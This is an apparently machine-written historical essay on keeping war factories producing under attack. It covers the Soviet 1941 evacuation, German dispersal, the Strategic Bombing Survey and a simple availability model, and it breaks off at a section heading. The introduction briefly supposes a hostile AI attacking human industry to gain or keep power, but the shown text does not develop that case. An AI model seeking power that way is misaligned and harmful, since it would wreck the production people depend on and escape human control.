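# Keeping war production going under attack: Soviet evacuation, German dispersal and the case of a hostile AI

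## Four ways to keep factories producing under attack

A country at war depends on its factories, so its enemy has reason to capture or wreck them. Governments have used four main methods to keep production going under attack. Evacuation means moving a factory's machines and workers to a region the attacker cannot reach. Dispersal means splitting one plant's work among many smaller sites so that no single strike stops it. Hardening means protecting a plant where it stands, with blast walls or with concrete or rock overhead. Concealment means keeping the attacker from learning where production takes place.

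Most of the experience of keeping factories producing under attack comes from two cases in the Second World War. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved much of its arms industry east, out of the path of the German army. In 1943 and 1944 Germany split its aircraft and arms plants into many small or underground sites to survive Allied bombing. Britain and Japan faced the same problem in that war, and Ukraine faces it now. It would return in a new form if a hostile AI tried to stop production. A hostile AI here means an AI system, or many acting together, that attacks human industry to gain or keep power. How much the old methods would help against one depends on why they worked in the cases where they did.

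### Armies and bombers

When an army overruns a factory, the defender loses the building and any machines left inside, and can't repair them for its own use unless its army retakes the place. But an invading army comes from a known direction, moves at a pace people can follow on a map, and eventually stops, so the defender usually has some warning and somewhere to go.

Bombers can reach any plant within their range in a few hours, wherever the front is, but they cannot occupy it. The lasting damage to German plants was also less than it looked. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), machine tools generally survived raids in far better condition than the buildings around them, and no single attack permanently shut down an indispensable industry. The bombers therefore had to return, and crews could make repairs between raids.

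### What each method can and cannot do

Evacuation gives the most complete protection of the four, as long as the attacker's range doesn't grow. According to Gilbert's *The Air Offensive Against Germany*, published in an engineering magazine in May 1946, the aircraft firm Focke-Wulf decided late in 1941 to leave Bremen, which was within range of heavy bombers, for sites in East Prussia, Poland and the country south-east of Berlin. Two years later, distance gave much less protection because the Americans had the P-51, a fighter with the range to escort bombers deep into Germany. The Survey found that in late February 1944 and the weeks that followed, Allied bombers hit every known aircraft plant in Germany.

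Dispersal makes each target "less lucrative" for an attacker, according to *JP 3-01*, the American military's 2017 manual on defence against air and missile attack. The manual deals with military forces and bases, but the reasoning also applies to industry: a raid on a small workshop may take nearly as much effort to mount as a raid on a large plant, and it stops far less production. Germany split 27 aircraft plants among 329 sites in March and April 1944, by Gilbert's count, or about twelve sites for each plant. Dispersal reduces efficiency, and it also makes defence harder because assets that stand close together can share anti-aircraft units. For that reason, the manual tells commanders to balance clustering against dispersal.

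Hardening means building a plant to survive being found and hit. It can work very well. Allied bombs did not penetrate the 12-foot concrete roofs of the German submarine pens on the French coast, and the raids on the pens achieved little. But the concrete doesn't cover most of the power lines and railways that serve a plant. It also takes a long time to pour, so *JP 3-01* advises commanders to harden in peacetime whenever they can.

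Concealment can be very cheap. Messerschmitt operated plants in narrow wooden buildings in the woods beside the autobahns. Allied reconnaissance noticed that aircraft were using level stretches of the road as runways, but Gilbert reports that no photograph ever located the plants and no bomber attacked one. However, a hidden wooden shed loses all its protection once the attacker learns where it is, whereas a concrete roof works just as well against an enemy who knows its location. In practice planners therefore combine the methods, and the forest plants were dispersed as well as hidden. SlashGear, in *Camo, Nets & More*, describes a recent Pentagon guide to protecting infrastructure from drones. The guide's slogan, "Harden, Obscure, Perimeter", also pairs hardening with concealment.

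### The Strategic Bombing Survey as a source

Much of the evidence on German industry under bombing goes back to the Strategic Bombing Survey, which the American Secretary of War established on 3 November 1944 on a directive from President Roosevelt. Civilians ran it, including the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the financier Paul Nitze. A staff of more than a thousand inspected several hundred German plants, cities and areas, questioned thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving leaders, and found records in barns, caves and, twice, coffins. They produced some two hundred detailed reports. *United States Strategic Bombing Survey Reports*, on ibiblio, lists studies ranging from the whole war economy to single factories, including one on underground and dispersal plants. The staff had no access to targets in Soviet-held territory, and Soviet industry was outside their task,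 so evidence on the Soviet evacuation has to come from other sources.

The Army Air Forces, which sponsored the Survey, had a stake in its findings because they were part of the US Army and wanted to become a separate service, which they did in 1947. Gentile (2000) argues in *Investigating Oneself* that air officers designed the Survey's structure and questions with that aim in view, so that an impartial report "was never really a possibility". His best evidence comes from late 1943, when General Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, asked a committee of eminent historians whether bombing could force Germany out of the war in the first three months of 1944. They said it could not. One of Arnold's generals complained of "a cold, factual, unimaginative report by professional historians", and the airmen later staffed the Survey with industrialists, economists and technical experts rather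 than historians.

A former member of the US Strategic Bombing Survey recalled in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* that the Air Force saw the economic findings as hostile to its mission and ignored them after publication. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (2008), General Spaatz, who had led the American strategic bombers in Europe, supposedly refused to read the report at all. The findings were probably not ignored in the long run, since Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), a reprint of the summary reports with a foreword commending their lessons to "modern airmen", had reached its seventh printing by 2001. Meilinger (2001), in *How Effective Is Strategic Bombing?*, a review of Gentile's book on the subject, objects that studying how the Survey worked is different from measuring what the bombs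 did.

I̶t̶ is possible to accept most of this at once.

The Survey's main conclusion, that Allied air power was decisive in western Europe, suited the airmen. Many of its other findings did not, such as the rise in German aircraft output straight after the heaviest raids on the aircraft plants. The findings that embarrassed the Survey's sponsor deserve more trust than those that pleased him. The summary report concludes that camouflage, dispersal and underground factories all helped somewhat, but that without control of the air "none was really effective". This conclusion bears directly on the four methods and calls for caution because an air force would want to hear it, though it may well be true.

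### A simple model of dispersal

Some arithmetic shows when splitting up a plant helps. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real campaign.

Suppose that strikes knock out a working site at an average rate *a*, and that repair crews restore it at an average rate *r*. Over a long period the site works this share of the time:

*r* / (*r* + *a*)

Engineers use the same formula for machines that break down and get repaired. Adams calls the result steady-state availability in *Formulas*, a NASA reference sheet. The formula assumes constant rates, so a site that has not been hit for a year is as likely to be hit tomorrow as one that reopened this morning. Adams notes that this assumption suits failures with random, external causes, and bombing fits that description reasonably well.

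If a plant works for an average of 60 days before a strike stops it and then needs 30 days of repair, *a* is 1/60, *r* is 1/30, and the plant works two thirds of the time.

If ten interchangeable sites replace the plant, each making a tenth of the same product, and the attacker strikes as often as before, each site goes 600 days between hits instead of 60. Each then works about 95% of the time (600/630), so total output also averages about 95% of capacity. Scattered sites waste effort on transport and supervision, but even if that cuts output by 20%, 76% remains, against 67% from the undivided plant. On these numbers, dispersal increases output as long as the inefficiency stays below about 30%.

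Few factories can be divided this easily. An aircraft needs wings, an engine and many other parts, and the obvious way to split the work is to have each site make one part. If ten sites make ten different parts, the final product needs all of them and nobody holds stocks, production runs only while every site is working. The chance of that is 0.952 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 61%, and the 20% loss from inefficiency brings average output down to 49% of capacity. The country would have produced more by keeping the plant whole. Even without the inefficiency, splitting it would have left the country slightly worse off, because a strike on a single plant sometimes hits when the plant is already out of action, while a strike on one of ten scattered sites nearly always hits one that is working.

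Multiplying the shares together is standard practice, but Sherwin (2000), in *Steady-state desires availability*, calls it wrong for machines, because parts standing idle during a breakdown are not at risk of failing. With his correction, the chain of ten works two thirds of the time, the same as the single plant, or 53% after the loss. Bombers can hit an idle factory as easily as a busy one, so the lower figure from multiplying seems the better guide, though dispersal gains nothing with either method.

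Reserve stocks and duplicate factories both protect the output of the ten-part chain. If each part has a 30-day reserve that is full at the moment of each hit, the reserve lasts through most repairs, and output rises to about 84%. If each part has two factories, each able to meet the whole need, and the same strikes are spread over all twenty sites, shortages almost vanish.

| Arrangement | Output before inefficiency | Output after a 20% loss |
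|---|---|---|
| One plant | 67% | 67% (no dispersal, no loss) |
| Ten interchangeable sites | 95% | 76% |
| Ten sites, ten different parts, no stocks | 61% | 49% |
| The same, with 30 days' stock of each part | 84% | 67% |
| Ten parts, two full-capacity sites for each | 99% | 80% |

So dispersal protects output only when combined with duplication or stocks, and with a month's stock the chain does only as well as the plant it replaced. Duplication and stocks both require money and capacity in advance. Germany had some of each. Gilbert found that its aircraft plants typically had two production centres for every part, and the Survey credits stocks with helping industry through the raids on ball-bearing factories.

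The formula also suggests why evacuation suits a country facing an army better than one facing bombers. When an army takes a plant, *r* and the plant's future output are both zero, so any move that saves the machines is a gain. Under bombing, the plant in the example would still work two thirds of the time if it stayed. If moving it halts production for three months, it loses the equivalent of two months' full output and needs another six months at its new, safe site to make up the loss.

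All of this rests on assumptions that an attacker can break. One is that the number of strikes is fixed. That was roughly reasonable when a strike meant something like the 200 heavy bombers that attacked the ball-bearing town of Schweinfurt in August 1943, and only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. If the attacker can instead make ten small, accurate strikes with the resources needed for one big one, each site works only two thirds of the time. Ten interchangeable sites then yield 53% after the loss, and the ten-part chain without stocks runs less than 2% of the time.

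In the model, the strikes are also independent of one another. But an attacker who obtains a list of sites can hit them all in the same week, disabling the duplicates together.

The formula also assumes that repairs are complete, which was far too optimistic for the large synthetic oil plant at Leuna. The Allies attacked it 22 times in about a year, or once every two and a half weeks. Crews had it partly running again about ten days after the first attack, and within a week after each of the next three. At those rates, the formula predicts that a plant would work over 60% of the time. The Survey found that Leuna averaged only 9% of capacity, because it came back weaker after successive raids and the bombers deliberately returned once it was running again.

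Finally, the sites share no supplies that an attacker can cut. Real factories depend on parts, materials or services that many plants need and few suppliers provide. The Ford truck works at Cologne escaped attack in the second half of 1944, yet its output fell sharply because bombs had destroyed its component suppliers and hit its power supply. Schkopau, the largest of Germany's synthetic rubber plants, stopped because its hydrogen came from Leuna. Ten smaller plants on the same pipe would have stopped too.

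## The industry the Soviet Union had built in the east before 1941

An evacuated factory cannot produce anything until its machines have floor space, electric power, metal and skilled workers. In 1941 the Urals and western Siberia, more than a thousand miles behind the frontier, had some of each, but not enough. The largest plants there were less than ten years old.

### Steel, tractors and railway cars

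The biggest project was Magnitogorsk, a steelworks and new city beside a mountain of iron ore in the southern Urals. Construction began in 1929 under the first Five-Year Plan, Stalin's crash programme of industrialization, and an American firm, Arthur McKee & Company, helped plan and supervise the work. In 1932 the managers started the furnaces although the Americans had told them the works wasn't ready, and a few days later they had to shut the furnaces down for serious repairs. By 1933 Magnitogorsk was making steel, and it grew into the country's largest steel plant.

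The Urals had plenty of ore but little coal suitable for making iron, so the coal came from the Kuznetsk basin in Siberia, roughly 2,000 km further east. The government built a second steelworks there, at Stalinsk. After the war, Time's *Background For War* still called the coal's journey to the Urals "a long haul". The Urals steelworks at Magnitogorsk was out of the German army's reach, but it couldn't run for long without the railway that brought its coal.

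The territory that Germany occupied or cut off in the first six months of the invasion had produced over 60% of Soviet pig iron before the war, so the rest of the country, including central Russia, had produced less than 40%. A reasonable estimate is that the east produced about a third of Soviet steel in 1940, and its share of arms was probably smaller. When the tank industry switched to new models in 1940, the work went to plants in Leningrad, Gorky and Stalingrad, among others. All three cities are on the Volga or west of it.

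Chelyabinsk, also in the southern Urals, had a giant tractor plant. It was designed in Detroit by 40 Soviet and 14 American engineers and builders, according to *"Tankograd". How the USSR tracked vehicle forge was born*, a popular article in Military Review that draws on a book by the Swedish historian Lennart Samuelson. According to a tractor wiki on Fandom, construction began in August 1930, more than 300 foreign companies supplied equipment, and the first tractor, a copy of an American Caterpillar, was built in 1933. By 1936 the plant had reached its planned output of 100 tractors a day. The next year it switched to a diesel model, and annual output fell from 29,059 to 12,085, according to another Military Review article, *Chelyabinsk Tractor Plant. Tanks and aliens*.

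The plant at Nizhny Tagil, further north in the Urals, opened in 1936 to build railway freight cars, which the country badly needed. The third Five-Year Plan, for 1938 to 1942, called for 178,000 large ones. Both plants would make tanks during the war. Planners intended the Chelyabinsk plant from the start to build artillery haulers as well as farm tractors. Melnikova-Raich (2011) describes other Soviet plants designed by the Detroit architect Albert Kahn's firm that also went from making tractors to making tanks.

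Power and transport were much weaker than the factories. Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, admitted to the Communist Party congress in March 1939 that builders had completed only 55% of the previous plan's power-station programme. Electricity output had nearly met its target only because operators overloaded the existing stations. Soviet railways already carried more than twice as much freight per kilometre of track as American ones. These figures are national, but they suggest that the east would have little spare power or transport for the machinery it was about to receive. Harrison (2008), in *Industry and the Economy*, judges that the eastern regions were largely or entirely unprepared to provide the transport, power, labour and housing that the evacuated plants would need.

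### Duplicate plants

At the same congress Molotov presented a policy that looks in hindsight like preparation for the German invasion two years later. Planners were to stop putting new factories in Moscow, Leningrad and several other big industrial centres. They were also to stop building plants so specialized that the whole country would depend on one of them for a product. Instead, they were to build duplicate plants, many of them in the east.

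Molotov mostly gave economic reasons. He wanted industry closer to its raw materials and customers, to spare the railways, and he wanted poorer regions to develop. He also complained that officials loved gigantic projects and never finished them. His example was a Moscow power station that had been under construction since 1932, while several smaller ones could already have been running. He discussed defence most openly when he turned to the Soviet Far East, which he called a "mighty outpost" and which was to make as many of its own supplies as it could. But the likely enemy there was Japan, and factories on the Pacific coast would have had little protection from it.

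A public speech is weak evidence about fear of invasion, because no head of government would list the provinces he expected to lose. Foreign newspapers inferred a military advantage from the oil plans. In New Zealand, the Nelson Evening Mail's *SOVIET'S THIRD FIVE-YEAR PLAN* (1939) said that a new oil base between the Volga and the Urals would be less vulnerable to attack than the main oilfield at Baku, on the Caspian Sea. The planners wanted 7 million tons a year from the new fields by the end of 1942, about an eighth of intended national output.

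The invasion came eighteen months before the plan was due to end. *1938-1941*, a celebratory account of the period, reports that 3,000 large new enterprises were finished in three years, but that total covers the whole country and gives little indication of how many duplicates were finished in the east. The account also reports that between January 1939 and January 1941 the state's emergency stocks of iron grew fivefold and those of copper and zinc more than doubled. These stocks may have done as much to make up for lost suppliers as some of the unfinished duplicates.

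### Was Soviet industrialization a preparation for war?

Historians working in the archives have found that military concerns were central to Stalin's industrialization, which economists on both sides of the Cold War had mostly described as a development programme with civilian goals. Harrison (2008), in *Stalinism and the Economics of Wartime*, credits Nikolai Simonov, Samuelson, David Stone and others with showing that security weighed heavily in Stalin's decisions of the late 1920s to speed up industrial growth and hold down consumption. Soviet leaders had in mind the lesson of the First World War, when the Russian economy broke down under the strain of supplying the army.

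From the mid-1920s, Soviet military leaders worked out how to mobilize all of industry for war, according to Samuelson's *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* (Stockholm School of Economics). Harrison's *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (2000) dates the start of serious mobilization planning within industry itself to the early 1930s.

Stone and the economic historian R. W. Davies disagree about when this militarized the Soviet economy. Stone argues that it had happened by the end of the first Five-Year Plan in 1932, citing the army's influence on plans and the military character of many institutions. Davies replies that the defence industry and defence spending were still small then, and that full militarization came only in the late 1930s.

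The spending figures support Davies. The defence industry's share of industrial investment was 3.3% in 1928/29 and 7.8% in 1932, but over 30% in the plan for 1941. Defence rose from 8% of national output in 1937 to 17% in 1940. However, these figures count a tractor plant laid out with artillery haulers in mind as civilian investment, and Stone's argument is about such plants. Harrison thinks both men are partly right, because Stalin first wanted to be able to switch industry to war quickly, and mass output of weapons came later. If so, the eastern plants were part of a military policy even when they made nothing military. This does not show whether anyone put them in the east because he expected to lose the west.

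### Interchangeable parts

In the early 1930s, parts from one Soviet arms factory often didn't fit weapons from another, so army mechanics in the field couldn't be sure that a replacement would fit. The parts differed because skilled workers and engineers in each plant kept improving designs that Moscow had already approved. Each change also interrupted production and raised costs.

The government spent the mid-1930s forcing most defence factories to adopt standard designs, interchangeable parts and mass production, against strong resistance from the plants. It had been attacking craft methods more widely since 1929, first by destroying village handicrafts and then by setting young factory workers against older craftsmen. This campaign went beyond management reform, and Harrison includes the purges of 1937 and 1938 among its stages.

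Harrison considers the experience Soviet workers gained in mass production before the war worth more than the weapons they built. Between 1930 and 1940 Soviet factories built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft, but a large part of the stock held in June 1941 was lost at once or proved unusable. The workers kept their experience, and by 1943 the average weapon cost three fifths of what it had in 1940. But Harrison doubts that factories could have learned mass production before the war without building thousands of aircraft and tanks that turned out to be useless.

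His wider case is an argument by elimination, based on a comparison with Germany. The two countries had industrial workforces of similar size. Soviet output per worker was probably at most 40% of the German level, and both countries had flawed mobilization plans. Yet Soviet industry made far more weapons in 1942, which leaves the production system as the most likely explanation. Some direct evidence supports him, since at the start of 1944 Germany was building 42 types of aircraft, compared with 18 in the Soviet Union.

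An argument by elimination depends on having considered every alternative. Harrison also admits that the figures are imperfect and that many of the witnesses, on both sides, were praising or excusing themselves. It seems safe to say that mass production mattered a great deal, but its exact share of the credit is much less certain.

Standard parts probably also helped the Soviet Union when it had to move its factories. A plant that receives equipment from two others can start production sooner if all three already work to the same drawings. A surviving supplier can also replace a lost one without anyone redesigning the product.

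The army had also brought in more suppliers. Harrison (1994), in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*, finds that hundreds of civilian firms were making ammunition, tank parts and special steels well before the invasion. But specialization created new bottlenecks. Defence plants had first call on materials, so they could rely on outside suppliers, which was safe only while those suppliers kept delivering.

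### Factories in the invader's path

Many of those suppliers, and much of the arms industry itself, were in the west and south. Leningrad and Ukraine already had railways, power and skilled labour, so a new arms factory could start work sooner there than in the Urals. Harrison finds that planners kept placing too many new defence plants in these regions during the late 1930s. Building there was reasonable if war was close and the army could hold the frontier. The main mill for rolling tank armour was at Mariupol, in south-eastern Ukraine, which suggests that Stalin's government did not expect a deep invasion.

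Soviet war plans assumed that the army would defend the frontier and quickly go over to a victorious offensive. Harrison argues that the repression of those years prevented anyone from realistically estimating what the army would need in any other kind of war. Towns, ministries and workplaces all had mobilization plans, but many were superficial or fanciful. The plans did accustom people to the idea that everyone would have something to do when war came, which Harrison considers a real gain.

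Historians differ on how far the Soviet Union had planned for evacuation. Harrison writes that "no thought had been given" to saving vital plants just behind the front. Samuelson reports that the contingency plans included evacuation projects, which named important factories near the border, within range of enemy bombers, and prepared places for them in the interior. John Scott, an American who had worked as a welder at Magnitogorsk, heard that an electrical equipment plant had moved to Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, in 1940 and was working normally by March 1941.

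Harrison's wording is therefore probably too strong. The Soviet Union went to war with some evacuation projects, but no comprehensive plan. Moving some plants away from the border is a much smaller task than evacuating the industry of Ukraine and Leningrad while the army retreats, and Samuelson agrees that the pre-war plans did not cover the disasters of 1941. A review of his book on Chelyabinsk in Baltic Worlds traces the hurried evacuation to the concentration of industry in the west.

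Foresight probably deserves the smaller share of the credit for the industry in the east. Planners chose the site of Magnitogorsk for its ore, which surveyors had been measuring since 1828, and that of Stalinsk for its coal. The remote position also appealed to them, but almost any government that wanted much more steel would have come to these deposits eventually. Fear of war explains the speed of construction better than the choice of sites. It also helps explain why, by the mid-1930s, heavy industry and armaments took 85% of industrial investment while housing and consumer goods went short. The duplicate plants are the best evidence of foresight about geography, but the policy of building them came only two years before the invasion.

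Magnitogorsk received its first order for armour only after the Germans had crossed the frontier. It had not been preparing to replace Mariupol, and its engineers then had to work out how to make armour.

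## How Soviet factories were moved in 1941

The Soviet government had no general plan for moving factories, but it began almost as soon as Germany invaded on 22 June 1941. The next day Stalin told the managers of the Kirov works in Leningrad, which built heavy tanks, to look into moving to the Urals. On 24 June he ordered the evacuation of the armour mill at Mariupol. Both plants were still far behind the front. Harrison points out that these orders make sense only as insurance against a deep invasion lasting months or years. VVS Air War's *The Evacuation of the Soviet Aviation Industry in 1941* (2016) dates the decision in principle to the morning of the invasion.

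### Orders and destinations

On 24 June, the government set up an Evacuation Council to decide which plants would move, how and by when. The Council soon came under the State Defence Committee (GKO), the small body under Stalin that ran the Soviet war effort from 30 June. Uskov and Starodubtsev's *Evacuation of Industrial Enterprises to Kuzbass (1941–1942)* (2025) describes a decree of 27 June under which arms plants were to leave first, followed by metalworks, engineering works and power stations. The trains also had to take raw materials and food. A factory could leave only on a government decision or, if it was very close to the fighting, on the order of the local army command.

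The Council had to find destinations with enough floor space, fuel, power and labour. Few places had all four, and the people's commissariats (ministries) competed for them. *Evacuation of Moscow Automobile Plant named after Stalin during Great Patriotic War* (Pyankov and Sushkov, 2024) describes the search for a new site for ZIS, Moscow's big truck factory. On 16 July its commissariat proposed splitting it among several plants in the Urals and western Siberia. The state planning agency, Gosplan, replied on 25 July that the aircraft, weapons and ammunition commissariats had already reserved the most important of those plants.

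On 15 August three ZIS engineers wrote to Stalin to complain that six weeks had passed without a decision. The next day a Gosplan official asked for more time, because the arms plants had to go first and the railways could not carry all of Moscow's factories at once. The managers then found customs warehouses at Ulyanovsk, on the Volga, but the foreign trade commissariat, which owned them, did not want to give them up. Gosplan took the factory's side on 1 October, the day before the German offensive towards Moscow began.

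### Dismantling, loading and unloading

Commissariats and factory directors were responsible for taking the machines apart, getting them safely onto the trains and installing them at the new site. Fitters and engineers from each factory had to travel with the equipment.

The tank industry's first move went almost exactly as intended. On 5 July the GKO ordered the Kirov works to send its diesel-engine shop to a turbine factory in Sverdlovsk. *Evacuation of Factories of Armor Industry in 1941* (Ermolov, 2010), a study based on Soviet archives, reports that the staff loaded each section's machinery onto a single train. The 16 trains carried 1,022 machines, a thousand tonnes of materials and half-finished parts, 3,260 employees and about 6,000 members of their families. All the trains had left by 23 July and arrived by 15 August. Even so, the new plant built only 204 of the 500 engines planned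 for 1941.

Heavy equipment was much harder to move. One rolling mill at Mariupol, with rollers 1.25 metres across, needed 800 wagons. Workers there also evacuated a 2,300-tonne press.

Most of the evacuated tank plants moved in with a factory that already had workshops, materials and housing. Ermolov considers this one of the best features of the planning. Uskov and Starodubtsev count 94 enterprises whose equipment went to the Kuznetsk coal basin in Siberia, where it was used to form 33 new factories. Plants that arrived late had to take whatever space was left. In January 1942 an engine factory from Voronezh got a coal company's garage. A Moscow transformer works got two workshops with 30% of the floor space it needed.

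Stalin ordered the destruction of all installations and stocks that crews could not move, to leave the Germans a wasteland. At Kharkov, in eastern Ukraine, the equipment left behind included boilers, cranes and compressors. In October the authorities mined Moscow's factories and transport links, though the Germans never reached them.

### When to leave

A factory loses about the same amount of output whenever it moves, so waiting doesn't increase total output. But waiting does provide more of that output early, when the army may need it more, and if the front holds, the factory won't have to move. The risk is losing the whole plant.

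In Leningrad the government waited too long. On 11 July the GKO told the Kirov works to prepare its tank shops for a move to Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals, but put off the departure indefinitely. On 26 August it ordered the move to begin, and three days later German troops cut the last railway out of the city. After that, people and machines could leave only across Lake Ladoga or by air. On 4 October the GKO ordered transport aircraft to bring out 10,500 workers within three weeks. Some of the workers and equipment stayed until the siege ended.

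At Kharkov the planners tried to move the tank plants without stopping production. The army command had hoped to stop the Germans at the Dnieper, so the GKO did not order the evacuation until 12 September, when disaster at Kiev was already certain. Half the machines and workers were to go first. The other half would keep building tanks and leave only when the first half was producing again in the east. The orders specified 14,090 wagons for three Kharkov plants and the Mariupol works, and new wooden houses for 40,000 people. Ermolov admires these documents but says they had nothing to do with reality.

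Under the original plan, Plant No. 183, Kharkov's main tank factory, had until 10 November to ship its first half. On 4 October the GKO abandoned that plan and gave the plants until 15 October to send everything. German troops entered Kharkov on 25 October.

Later figures show heavier losses than the reports written just after the last trains left, which said that the plants had saved nearly everything. Plant No. 183 had almost 18,000 manual workers in 1940, and only 2,859 of them reached Nizhny Tagil. About 1,500 wagons of evacuated equipment arrived there, although the plan had called for 2,100 from Plant No. 183 alone. At the end of December, more than two months after loading finished, 1,255 wagons from that plant, a Kharkov engine plant and Mariupol were still missing.

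Waiting did much less harm around Moscow. On 9 October Vyacheslav Malyshev, the commissar for the tank industry, asked to keep about 2,500 machines in the city's factories "until the very last moment" to build T-60 light tanks. Tank Archives' *T-60s for Moscow* (2015) translates his letter. The GKO agreed the next day and asked for 30 to 35 tanks a day by 25 October. On 19 October it reversed its decision and ordered the tank machinery out at once, but the trains still left without the fighting interfering.

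The historian Mikhail Mukhin finds that the mass evacuation of defence plants did not begin until October, and blames organizational errors for the delay. Ermolov argues that the leadership knew how much would be lost in a move and had good reason not to empty regions that were not yet in danger. His argument fits what happened in Moscow, but the evidence from Leningrad supports Mukhin, because the Kirov tank shops there had a destination seven weeks before the Germans cut the railway.

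The aircraft industry seems to have started earlier. *Factories and shipyards*, a numbered list of Soviet defence plants, lists aero-engine works as leaving Zaporozhye in August, and Voronezh and Moscow in September. Its months are not always reliable, however. It also lists one of Moscow's tank plants as leaving in September, but the GKO did not order that move until October.

### From order to first delivery

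Aircraft Plant No. 1 built fighters at Khodynka, in Moscow. In October 1941 it left for Kuibyshev (now Samara), on the Volga, and absorbed a local factory, Plant No. 122. Plant No. 18, which built bombers at Voronezh, left for Kuibyshev the same month. By December the aircraft commissariat had opened another plant, No. 30, on the site No. 1 had just left. By July 1942 it had opened others on two more vacated sites in Moscow and one at Rybinsk, further north.

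In hindsight, these four factories could have stayed where they were. Nobody could have known that in October, and moving them was a reasonable precaution, but it meant losing a lot of production. Monthly aircraft output fell from over 2,200 in the third quarter of 1941 to just over 1,000 in the fourth (Harrison 1992, in *Barbarossa*). In December the industry delivered only 24% of its planned aero-engines. Harrison blames the autumn fall in aircraft output on the number of factories in transit, though shortages of metal and power must have contributed.

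For the time between an order and the first finished product, the best-dated case is a group of three Moscow plants that built light tanks and their parts:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 October 1941 | The GKO decides to merge the three plants and move them to Tashkent, in Central Asia |
| 10 October | It forbids them to move tank-making machinery without its permission |
| 19 October | It orders them to leave at once, for Sverdlovsk instead of Tashkent |
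| 25 November | They miss the deadline for the first tank |
| 15 December | They complete the first tank |
| 1 January 1942 | 1,286 of the 1,842 machines delivered are working |

The first tank therefore came 57 days after the final order. Ermolov regards this move as one of the easier ones. The plants used about 3,500 wagons instead of the 2,000 they had been promised, and 470 of them had not arrived by 1 January. Most of the machines arrived, but only about 3,500 of the plants' 11,527 employees reached Sverdlovsk. Some of the others had gone elsewhere with the plants' sidelines, such as ammunition and motorcycle engines.

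### How much moved

The usual total is 1,523 large enterprises moved. Edwards, in *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*, uses it for enterprises involved in defence production that moved across 1941 and 1942. Harrison puts more than 1,500 enterprises in the first wave alone, which ended with 1941. Mukhin counts 1,350, but includes only large defence enterprises that went east in the second half of 1941. Some totals exceed 2,500, presumably because they include smaller plants and partial moves. The Evening Post's *Soviet Industry*, published in New Zealand on 31 October 1941, quoted a correspondent who said that a thousand factories had already moved successfully, a wartime claim that his readers could not check.

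Even for a single region, the number of evacuated factories depends on what historians count. Soviet studies from the 1960s listed 50 plants evacuated to the Kuznetsk basin. A local historian, N. P. Shuranov, raised this to 79 in 1995 and 82 in 2000. The latest figure, 94, comes from newly available documents and includes factories that sent only part of their equipment. A factory could also be split up. Planners divided the machinery of the Kharkov tractor works among five plants in four cities, so it could count as one departure or five arrivals.

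The volume moved is probably a more useful measure than the number of enterprises. Harrison writes of a million railway wagonloads, and estimates very roughly that the evacuation involved up to one eighth of all Soviet industrial assets. If his figures are about right, most of Soviet industry never moved. Some of it was already in the east or in parts of central Russia that the Germans didn't reach, and the Germans captured much of the rest.

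Nearly half the evacuated factories went to the Urals. Most of the others went to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and Central Asia. The number of people who fled or moved east is even less certain than the number of factories, because the records are poor. Edwards puts the total number of civilian evacuees at 17 to 25 million, most of whom had no connection with an evacuated factory.

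A second, smaller wave followed in the summer and autumn of 1942, when the Germans advanced on Stalingrad. Two of the five plants chosen to receive the Kharkov tractor works' machinery were there. Aircraft Plant No. 23 had already had to move twice in 1941, from Leningrad to Moscow in June and then to Novosibirsk, in Siberia, in October. More distant destinations were safer, but the wagons took longer to return for the next load.

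### Lost trains and idle machines

The evacuation seems to have lost a great deal of equipment through confusion. By the winter the railways were full of goods whose owners nobody could identify, which officials called "undocumented freight". Tank factories that had lost their own machines took some of this freight. This put machines into use quickly, but they could be machines that another factory was missing.

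The locomotive works at Kolomna, near Moscow, had far fewer losses. Its director posted a representative at every station along the route to the town of Kirov, so he always knew where his trains were. The works moved 2,590 machines in 3,260 wagons, along with 4,840 employees and 5,192 of their relatives. Ermolov judges this the most successful of the Moscow-area moves. Kolomna's success suggests that many of the losses elsewhere were avoidable, although it also had more time than Kharkov and was not under immediate threat from German troops.

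Edwards describes how, closer to the front, orders arrived too late and officials fled instead of managing the evacuation. Crowds of frightened civilians, with and without permission to leave, overwhelmed the stations. Factories also ran short of wagons and of people to dismantle and load the machinery. Unloading became a serious problem too, and when the government dissolved the Evacuation Council on 25 December 1941, it moved the staff to a new committee for unloading freight. Some factories that had moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

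### Why the evacuation was possible

The Soviet Union had room to retreat and some time to use it, since more than three months passed between the invasion and the attack on Moscow. German decisions also helped. Ermolov thinks the Germans underrated Kharkov, since their main thrust in the south went towards Melitopol and then Rostov. If they had gone straight for Kharkov after Kiev, there would have been little time to evacuate the tank plants.

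Central control of the railways also mattered. The GKO could assign thousands of wagons to a single factory and change its destination by decree. When the Kharkov plants suddenly needed the site at Nizhny Tagil, it sent the Kirov works to Chelyabinsk instead. Even so, Harrison calls the evacuation "an act of inspired improvisation" and says individual leaders played the key roles, among them Lazar Kaganovich, who also ran the railways. The railways had to carry supplies to the front while bringing factories back from it. Despite central control, the decision on ZIS was slow.

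Historians often note that the German air force did not keep up attacks on the railways or the factories in the east. Distance is enough to explain this for the Urals. Samuelson, writing for the Stockholm School of Economics, says the new industrial zones were beyond the reach of even long-range German raids. The aircraft plants at Kuibyshev and Kazan, on the Volga, were closer to the front, especially in 1942, so distance protected them less than it did the tank plants in the Urals.

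The evidence on the railways is less direct. Moscow is the best test, because German aircraft could easily reach it in October and November 1941. Ermolov finds that military action did not disrupt the evacuation there. About 87% of the light-tank plants' wagons had reached Sverdlovsk by 1 January. Ermolov attributes none of the missing wagons to bombing, and the amount of unclaimed freight on the railways suggests that many had gone astray. At Leningrad, German ground forces rather than aircraft cut the last line.

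These cases suggest that bombing probably did little to stop the evacuation of the tank industry. They do not show how often German aircraft attacked the railway lines, or whether a determined campaign against junctions and bridges would have succeeded. Such a campaign could have done a great deal of damage, because the railways were already short of wagons and carrying traffic in both directions.

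## Restarting tank production in Chelyabinsk and Nizhny Tagil

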